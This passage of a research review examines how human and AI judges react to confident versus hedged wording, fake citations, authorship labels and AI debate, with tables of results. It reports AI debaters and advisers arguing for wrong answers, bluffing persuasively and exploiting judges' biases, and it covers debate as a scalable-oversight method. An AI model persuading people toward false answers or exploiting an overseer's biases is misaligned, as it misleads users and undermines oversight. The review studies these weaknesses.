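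The drop from 87.3% on plain answers to 87.0% on hedged ones is one verdict in 300. But these totals combine correct and incorrect answers, so we should compare them with the AI judges' totals, not with the judges' losses on correct answers alone. The table gives those totals, calculated from the published results, with GPT-4-turbo's figures corrected as above.

| Judge | Plain | Hedged | Change (points) |
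|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.3% | 87.0% | −0.3 |
| Llama-3-70B | 91.0% | 89.9% | −1.1 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 90.6% | 88.8% | −1.8 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 81.3% | 78.8% | −2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 89.6% | 79.7% | −9.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 88.0% | 61.8% | −26.2 |

With 300 human verdicts per version, the control could miss a true drop of about 5 points by chance. So it is good evidence that hedges affected GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B more than they affected people, but it can't show that people differed from the other three judges.

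It also tells us little about how people judge without a reference answer. An annotator given the reference "Neil Young" only has to look for that name, and can ignore how sure the writer sounds. Sah and colleagues' participants likewise relied on accuracy when they had free feedback, and on confidence when they had none. The crowdworkers who missed most of the errors in assertive AI answers also had no reference answers.

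The AI judges had the same reference answers as the people, so the comparison is fair. On this task, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B departed from the human pattern because they reacted to a cue they didn't need. But the result doesn't justify the broader claim that people lack the bias.

Lee and colleagues did not include a human control for the pairwise part because people's background knowledge would vary. That is a reasonable worry if the aim is to measure accuracy, but people who don't know the answer are the ones we would expect to rely on confidence.

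### A penalty that disappeared

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, set out to extend EMBER to other languages and got a different result. They wrote 320 short factual questions, each in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), with a right and a wrong answer. Each answer had a hedged version and an "assertive" one, which was a plain statement, for a total of 5,120 answers. The only judge was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, and it always had the reference answer.

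A pilot with five questions seemed to confirm the bias. GPT-4o-mini accepted 19 of 20 correct plain answers (95%) and 12 of 20 correct hedged ones (60%). Datta and Baitalik read through the errors and found that some of the hedged sentences, especially in Hindi, were unnatural or ambiguous enough for the judge to misread.

They rewrote the sentence templates, added automatic checks and ran the full test. This time the judge accepted 99.84% of the correct plain answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. Seven of its ten errors came from one question, where the benchmark counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon.

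The full test had 320 questions instead of five, so the rewriting wasn't the only change. But the 35-point penalty disappeared even though the judge was the same.

This suggests that the penalty depends heavily on the choice of hedge, but it doesn't refute EMBER, whose hedges were in English and passed a check by human readers. Datta and Baitalik used mild hedges such as "I think" and "probably", whereas EMBER's list includes "I don't know". Their questions may also have been easier to mark, and GPT-4o-mini may be less sensitive to hedges than GPT-4o. Breaking EMBER's results down by phrase would help settle this. If GPT-4o rejected few answers that began "I'm not sure" but many that began "I cannot provide a definitive answer", the penalty would fall mainly on answers that sound like refusals.

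### Why a near-total tie preference can be a weak one

In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o-mini preferred plain answers to hedged ones. It could choose either answer or declare a tie, and Datta and Baitalik randomized the order. Each row of the table covers 1,280 pairs.

| Pair | Plain answer won | Hedged answer won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
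| Hedged correct, plain wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The tie preference was almost 100%, while the reversal rate was under 0.2%. These results are compatible because a tie preference measures how consistently a judge favors confident wording, not how much weight it gives that wording.

A judge that gave an answer 10 points for being correct and 0.1 points for being plain, and never made random errors, would choose the plain answer in every tie but would never choose a wrong answer over a correct one. The judge called "Favors confidence" in the first section's table of invented judges is much easier to mislead. Its tie preference is only 73%, but it picks the confident wrong answer 27% of the time.

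Consistency also complicates the comparison with people. The human ratings suggested that people choose a plain answer over an equally good hedged one somewhere between just above 50% and nearly 90% of the time. GPT-4o-mini is clearly above that range. But a single human rater is inconsistent from one pair to the next. Suppose each of 25 people independently prefers the plain answer 70% of the time. A majority of them will then choose it in about 98% of pairs, although nobody's preference has become any stronger. An AI judge that always gives the verdict it considers most probable behaves like this panel. (Reward models turn a slight preference into a fixed rule in much the same way.)

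To compare how strongly people and AI judges prefer confident answers, researchers could gradually improve the hedged answer, for example by adding useful details, and measure how much better it has to be before each group chooses it.

#### Why the judge didn't call a tie

GPT-4o-mini declared four ties when both answers were correct and 1,134 when both were wrong. If it simply favored a confident tone, we might have expected the plain answer to win more often in both cases.

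One possible reason is that the judge was matching answers to the reference, which was short and direct. A plain correct answer resembles such a reference more closely than a hedged one does, but when both answers are wrong, neither matches. Datta and Baitalik also suspect that short factual questions favor short, direct answers, and they don't claim that the judge is biased against hedging in general. Another possibility is that the judge slightly penalized hedging in correct answers and slightly rewarded it in wrong ones. Repeating the test with a hedged reference answer would help distinguish these explanations.

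Even a weak preference for confident wording matters if the two answers are often equally correct. On easy questions, two good models will usually both be right, so the wording will decide most comparisons. A model trained on these verdicts would learn to stop hedging correct answers, even though the judge almost never got the facts wrong.

### How the judging procedure changes the result

Asking a judge to reason before it decides has had mixed results as a remedy. When Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B write out its reasoning, the loss from hedging the correct answer fell from 16.5 to 7.7 points in pairwise judging but rose from 3.0 to 13.6 points when the model marked single answers (pointwise judging). Warning the model that epistemic markers "may be deceiving" had less effect, reducing the pairwise loss to 14.2 points and increasing the pointwise loss to 4.3.

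Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, compared three procedures on longer texts. They had a language model write two summaries of the same document, meant to be of about equal quality. Two human annotators checked 100 of these pairs and judged 94 and 92 of them to be ties. The researchers then rewrote one summary in a more assertive tone, without changing its facts, and measured how far the judges' choices moved toward it.

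The judges were five small open models, including Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Under the simplest procedure, the judge gave a verdict and a brief explanation. Under another, it first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. Under the most elaborate, it wrote notes on each criterion, quoting passages as evidence, and then scored the summaries from those notes alone.

| Procedure | Shift toward the assertive summary | Explanations that echoed the assertive tone | Ties before the rewriting |
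|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4–11 points | 48–67% | 0% |
| Criteria first | 8–14 points | 50–70% | 71–84% |
| Evidence first | 0–2 points | 18–26% | 82–94% |

(The ranges cover the five judges.)

Listing criteria made the judges more susceptible to an assertive tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that a criterion such as fluency gives the judge another chance to reward that tone. Collecting evidence first nearly eliminated the tone's effect.

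Part of that improvement may come from the ties. A judge that called every pair a tie would show no shift, and the evidence-first judges came close to doing so. That was right for these pairs, since the human annotators also saw mostly ties. But the procedure is only useful if the judge can still recognize a better summary when there is one. The researchers also give no confidence intervals, so the smallest shifts may be due to chance.

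With direct verdicts, a shift of 4 to 11 points corresponds to a tie preference of roughly 54% to 61%. This is far below GPT-4o-mini's figure for short answers and close to the 52% to 57% rate at which human raters favored unhedged texts in the preference data. The similarity to the human figures may be a coincidence, because the texts, judges and rewordings all differed. But tone plausibly matters less in a long summary, which gives a judge many other things to compare, than in two short sentences that differ only by "I think".

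### Newer judges

The AI judges studied so far are small, old or both. More capable judges make fewer of these errors but still make some.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tested 11 AI judges on 351 pairs of answers from a collection of human preferences. A language model rewrote the better answer in each pair to sound less assertive and the worse one to sound more assertive. The researchers then counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

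| Judge | Correct verdicts that became wrong |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.0% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 35.3% |
| Prometheus-7B | 68.4% |

Prometheus is a model trained specifically to judge. The three other specialized judges also did badly, with rates of 26% to 46%. They are fairly small models, so their size may have contributed as much as their training.

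For the best judges, these rates probably overstate the bias, because they leave out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Across all 12 biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2 points of accuracy. GPT-3.5-turbo's figures were 1,087 and 118, a net loss of over 21 points.

Another feature of the design could make the bias look smaller than it is. Zhou, Huang and colleagues checked each rewritten pair with Gemini 2.5 Pro, itself a strong AI judge, and kept the pair only if Gemini still preferred the answer that people had chosen. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed the meaning, but it would also have removed pairs in which an assertive tone led Gemini to choose the other answer. Other strong judges are most likely to make the same error on those pairs.

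#### Judges released in 2026

In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, researchers at Capital One tested more recent models as judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B, both released in 2026. They took 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and had a language model rewrite the wrong answers to sound certain and the right answers to sound unsure. The judges had no reference answer.

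| Judge | Wrong answer chosen | After a warning about confidence | Wrong answer chosen when it cited a fake source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 21.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.6% | 4.0% | 28.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.2% | 3.6% | 49.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the confident wrong answer five times in 500, while the other two judges did so about 37 times each. The researchers didn't test the judges on the answers before rewording them, so some of these errors may have nothing to do with tone. But a warning not to favor certainty or penalize doubt halved the errors, so tone probably caused many of them.

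These results may overstate how well the judges would do on harder material. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so the judges may have already learned the answers and not needed to rely on tone. The study didn't measure a tie preference, so these judges could still consistently prefer confident wording. It also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

The last column suggests that these judges are now more easily misled by false evidence than by a confident tone. One wrong answer cited an invented 2021 paper as proof that charging a phone past 100% kills it. Giving weight to a citation is more reasonable than giving weight to "It is an indisputable fact", because a real paper would be evidence and the judges could not check whether the cited one existed. Gemma 4 did no better than chance.

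Hedging may have contributed to these errors too. For the citation test, the researchers also rewrote the correct answers to sound casual, and at least one answer ended with "not totally sure though". The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the fake source.

### Labels that sway people more than models

The human annotators in EMBER resisted a cue that misled some AI judges, but the opposite can happen with labels that show who wrote a text.

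In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalization. Each participant saw either no labels or the same label on every comment. The label named a human author, an AI author or one of two combinations of the two. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same five conditions.

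People rated the fallacious comments 2.40 out of 5 on average when there was no label, 2.53 when the label named an AI, and 3.35 when it named a human. Labels made little difference to ratings of the sound comments, which averaged 3.84. Believing that a person had written a comment therefore made participants much less likely to mark down bad reasoning. They also finished sooner in the two conditions that gave a human the main role, which suggests that they checked the comments less carefully.

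The three models' ratings hardly changed with the label. Nahar and colleagues found no significant difference between any two labels after correcting for the number of comparisons, though the models didn't all judge the reasoning equally well.

People saw one label 32 times in a row and could build up an impression of the commenter, whereas the models rated each comment separately. The experiment also tested the effect of labels, not of expressed confidence. But it shows that AI judges don't simply copy or amplify every human shortcut, and that we can't infer their response to one cue from their response to another.

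A warning attributed to an authority can still sway AI judges. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two AI judges that checked whether another system had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. One had also seen a false warning attributed to an "expert", and it failed the work with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. This is a single example, but the judge that failed the work had the right answer available, much as GPT-4o did when it rejected hedged answers that matched the reference.

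## Debate and one-sided advice with human and AI judges

In the rewording tests, the judge reads a confident claim and has to decide alone whether the confidence is justified. In a debate, an opponent has an incentive to show that it isn't. Debate also makes a confident tone less informative, because both sides argue to win and neither gains much by hedging.

### What an opponent changes

In the earlier worked example, the more confident of two disagreeing speakers was right six times out of seven. Suppose instead that the speakers are debaters, and the one with the true answer sounds sure 95% of the time while the one with the false answer sounds sure 90% of the time. Exactly one of them would sound sure in 14% of debates. A judge who sided with the confident debater in those debates and flipped a coin in the rest would be right 52.5% of the time. If the debater with the false answer sounded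 sure more often than the other, the same judge would be right less than half the time.

AI debaters may be less persuasive when they argue against their own views. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models for their views on 145 moral and contentious questions, then had them debate before an AI judge. The models won more often when they defended the view they had given. But when GPT-5 compared single arguments side by side, it rated those against the model's own view as better. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether sincerity helps a judge find the truth.

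An opponent may also partly substitute for feedback by pointing out an error and who made it while the judge still remembers the claim. But a debate doesn't confirm which claims are true. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the experimenters told students the correct answers, whereas a debater will attack true claims as well as false ones.

The table shows how much this matters in the example of calibrated speakers and bluffers. It gives the chance that a speaker is calibrated after they make one confident statement, if that chance was 80% beforehand.

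| What the listener learns next | Chance that the speaker is calibrated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A convincing rebuttal, if 70% of false claims and 30% of true ones meet one | 62% |
| A convincing rebuttal, if 95% of false claims and 5% of true ones meet one | 43% |
| Proof that the statement was wrong | 36% |

A rebuttal can therefore replace feedback only if the judge can tell good rebuttals from bad ones. If convincing rebuttals were equally common for true and false claims, the figure would stay at 69%.

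### One adviser or two debaters

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested human judges on 121 claims about COVID-19, such as whether cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were skeptics. Each judge answered before and after three rounds of argument. In some sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was right about half the time. In others, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. The judges could question the models, which could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages.

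Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. These averages don't show how much a wrong adviser could mislead judges. The next table shows how often judges ended with the right answer (the debate column is calculated from the published totals).

| Judge's first answer | After a debate | After an adviser who disagreed | After an adviser who agreed |
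|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 85% | 49% | 90% |
| Wrong | 45% | 75% | 19% |

When an adviser argued against a judge's correct first answer, about half of the judges abandoned it. Only 15% did so when an opponent argued the other side. But debate also weakened good advice, since judges corrected 45% of their wrong first answers after a debate, compared with 75% after hearing only a truthful adviser.

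In these sessions, judges were right about 84% of the time after hearing a truthful adviser and 37% after hearing an untruthful one. At those rates, a single adviser is better than debate only if it argues for the truth more than about 70% of the time.

Debate also improved the judges' calibration. Their average Brier score fell from 0.272 to 0.231, whereas with a single adviser it rose from 0.266 to 0.335. Someone who always claimed 50% confidence would score 0.25, which is better than the judges scored after one-sided advice.

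The judges all did the single-adviser sessions first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them to the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Practice and selection could therefore account for some of debate's advantage, although first answers were about equally accurate in both formats.

#### Was it the confidence?

Rahman and colleagues instructed the adviser to put winning ahead of complete honesty, so it had little reason to hedge. But they neither varied nor measured how sure it sounded. They had two AI models classify the arguments. Debaters presented conflicting evidence in about two thirds of cases, and pointed out inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7% or 8%. Debate probably helped mainly by giving judges evidence that a single adviser would have left out, rather than by exposing unwarranted confidence.

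Better evidence on tone comes from a paid quiz. *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who earned a bonus for persuading. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers. They knew their chat partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

When the persuader argued for the right answer, quiz takers chose it 88.6% of the time with Claude and 85.1% with a human. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, they chose it 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human. The researchers suggest that Claude did better because its messages expressed more conviction. Experiments on human advisers make this plausible, but the researchers found the difference by analyzing the texts afterward. Claude's language was also more sophisticated, and either feature could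 have made it more persuasive. Claude's influence faded over repeated questions while the humans' did not, so quiz takers may have become more wary of Claude.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* repeated the comparison between debate and a single adviser, using Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about little-known scientific and technological subjects such as supersonic aircraft. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After advice from a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, even though the judges became more confident.

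The 16-point gain seems to overstate the effect of debate. The debate judges happened to start well below 50%, and any who were guessing would have moved back toward 50% just by guessing again. Judging from the percentages, the two groups had about 92 and 80 judges, too few to show that their final scores differed. The direction does match Rahman and colleagues' result.

### How AI judges respond to the same arguments

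Rahman and colleagues also gave the COVID-19 claims to AI judges. After a debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, about the same as people (70.1%). With a single adviser, Qwen was right about 52% of the time and people 60%. A judge who always believed the adviser would score about 50%, so Qwen may have done little more than believe the adviser.

People and AI judges were similarly accurate but often made different mistakes. After debates, the default AI judges gave the same verdict as the human judge 67.9% of the time. We would expect about 58% if their errors were unrelated, so they shared some errors, perhaps because some claims were hard for everyone or some false arguments were convincing. After one-sided advice, they agreed only 52.2% of the time.

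Only AI judges evaluated a further set of claims, about climate. As with the COVID-19 claims, a truthful adviser raised accuracy, an untruthful one lowered it sharply, and accuracy was steadier with debate. Speaking order still affected GPT-4o's verdicts.

Asking GPT-4o to judge as a particular person, with that person's background and opinions about COVID-19, raised its accuracy after debates to 78.5%. This is surprising because half of those people were skeptics. Giving the judge a persona shouldn't be taken as a general remedy, though. In the study with Claude Opus 4.5, AI judges given a true or false belief about the subject mostly ended at 50% to 61% accuracy.

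Without an assigned belief, those judges usually knew the answer already, and debate had mixed effects.

| AI judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma, a very small model, fell from fairly good to no better than chance after a debate, even though each false argument came with a true one. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6 points after a debate and 8 after hearing a single adviser, so having an opponent gave it little protection.

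The researchers' experiments with assigned beliefs suggest one reason. When they gave Claude Sonnet 4 a true belief, a single adviser cut its accuracy from 92% to 75%, while a debate raised it slightly, from 91% to 93%. When they gave it a false belief, a single adviser raised its accuracy from 11% to 21%, while a debate lowered it from 13% to 8%. A debate always contains an argument for what the judge already thinks. Claude seems to have used that argument to keep its belief, which helps only a judge that starts out right. Debate did correct some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's false beliefs.

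These results don't show whether people are better judges than AI. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judges couldn't, and human judges were more accurate than AI judges in every format. Those AI judges are now old. The newer ones in the table already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate and could be misled on more questions.

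### Styles that work despite an opponent

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether an argument's style affects who wins a debate even when the opponent can rebut it. In each of four detective stories, two AI debaters accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty, and could reply to each other. The researchers rewrote one debater's speeches in one of four styles, each meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. The styles involved length, technical vocabulary, faulty reasoning and the placement of information. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

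The rewriting shifted verdicts toward the altered side by 8.6 percentage points (confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A debater who would otherwise have won half the time would win about 59% of the time. The shift occurred whether the altered side was right or wrong.

The estimates for the four styles, which didn't include expressed confidence, ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was significant alone. The researchers had screened the debates with six AI models, keeping an altered debate only if at least one model moved toward the altered side and none moved away. The 8.6-point estimate is therefore based on rewritings that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and a typical rewriting might have less effect. For the same reason, we can't use these debates to compare people with AI judges.

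The experiment is a weaker test of rebuttal than it seems, because the researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged. The opponent was still answering the original argument, so it couldn't point out a fallacy that the rewriting had introduced, as a live opponent might have.

Some evidence suggests that pointing out the alteration would help. After giving their verdicts, participants said whether either side had seemed biased. The 30% who correctly identified the altered side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This looks like the penalty for a speaker caught exaggerating. However, people who had already rejected a debater may have been more willing to call that debater biased.

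Speaking order appeared to have a larger effect than style. Participants were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when that debater spoke second. But each story used only one order, so this compares two stories with two others, and one pair may have been easier. Carro and colleagues found the reverse with their AI judge, which favored the second speaker when the debaters took turns. The second speaker has an advantage in that format because nobody can answer the last speech, including any bluff in it.

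### Discussion among AI judges

Several AI judges could also challenge each other before they give a verdict. In principle, this is another source of rebuttal, since the others can dispute one judge's unjustified claim.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that discussion usually made AI judges' verdicts less stable. They showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and counted how often the two verdicts conflicted. When three copies of the small model Qwen3-4B, playing different roles, discussed the answers first, conflicts rose from 13% to 33% of pairs on easy comparisons and from 39% to 65% on hard ones. With a larger Qwen model, conflicts rose from 18% to 26% on easy comparisons but fell from 65% to 52% on hard ones. Panels of different models that scored the answers separately, without discussion, were slightly more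 consistent than their best member.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an agent with a dominant tone can sway the others toward a bad argument. In one of their transcripts, the first agent declares that no scientific evidence links the Chicxulub asteroid impact to tektites (glassy pieces of melted rock). The claim is false, but the other two agents accept it, and the panel picks the worse answer.

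The confidence heuristic could explain the transcript, but other explanations fit equally well. The confident agent also spoke first, and all three agents were copies of one model, so the other two may not have known the correct facts either. Feng and colleagues didn't test a version in which the first agent says "I think". They also measured the panel's consistency, which doesn't show whether its answers were correct.

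In another set of panels, whether a judge was in the majority mattered more than its reported confidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that read a debate, voted, and then discussed it. Judges in the minority changed their verdict 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. Minority judges who were right reported more confidence than those who were wrong (81.5 against 78.7 out of 100), yet they changed their verdict somewhat more often (29% against 21%, a difference that could be due to chance). A judge's reported confidence may not match how sure its arguments sound, so these results don't rule out an effect of tone.

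Discussion worked better in panels that mixed models. In panels of seven copies of Claude, correct minority judges switched to the majority's answer 16.5% of the time and mistaken ones 8.6%. In panels of seven drawn from several models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion corrected more errors than it caused. The judges in the mixed panels were also assigned different personalities, which may have contributed. Requiring copies of Claude to reach a consensus did the most harm, lowering accuracy from 93% to 82% in panels where the majority started out correct.

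### An experiment that would isolate confidence

No published debate experiment appears to change only how confident the debaters sound while keeping their arguments the same, for either human or AI judges. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, came close. They had one copy of a model explain the true answer to a TruthfulQA question neutrally, while another copy defended a false answer forcefully and without any doubt. A third copy chose between them. They tested five small, open models, and all five sometimes chose the false answer, often with high confidence.

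But the two sides differed in much more than confidence. The false side used emotional language and different arguments, and it received no reply. There was also no neutral version of the false answer, so we can't tell how many of the errors a neutral one would have caused.

A better experiment could borrow from the mock trials, in which a witness made a mistake about a minor detail. Researchers would take debates on questions that the judges can't answer alone and add one small false claim to a debater's opening speech. The debater would state the claim with certainty in half of the transcripts and hedge in the other half, with all other wording the same. The debater who makes the mistake would have the right answer to the main question half the time.

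Judges would then see no reply to the false claim, a rebuttal from the opponent, or a note from the experimenters confirming that the claim was wrong. The rebuttal would be worded the same whether the claim was certain or hedged, so that the arguments stay fixed. The outcome measure is how much more often the debater wins after sounding certain than after hedging.

| What the judge does | No reply | Rebuttal | Confirmed error |
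|---|---|---|---|
| Treats a rebuttal like feedback | Certainty helps | Certainty hurts | Certainty hurts |
| Penalizes only confirmed errors | Certainty helps | Certainty helps | Certainty hurts |
| Follows confidence regardless | Certainty helps | Certainty helps | Certainty helps |
| Ignores confidence | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The results could also fall in between. Suppose certainty helped the debater by 10 points without a reply, but hurt by 5 points after a rebuttal and by 10 after a confirmed error. The rebuttal would then have lowered the effect of certainty by 15 points, which is 75% of the 20-point drop from feedback.

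People and AI judges should read the same transcripts, and researchers shouldn't use an AI judge to choose which ones to keep. The experiment would need about 1,060 independent verdicts in each of four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that a rebuttal changes the effect of certainty by 8.6 points. AI judges could produce that many in an afternoon, but a model that reads the same debate twice will usually give the same verdict, so the researchers would need hundreds of different debates rather than four detective stories.
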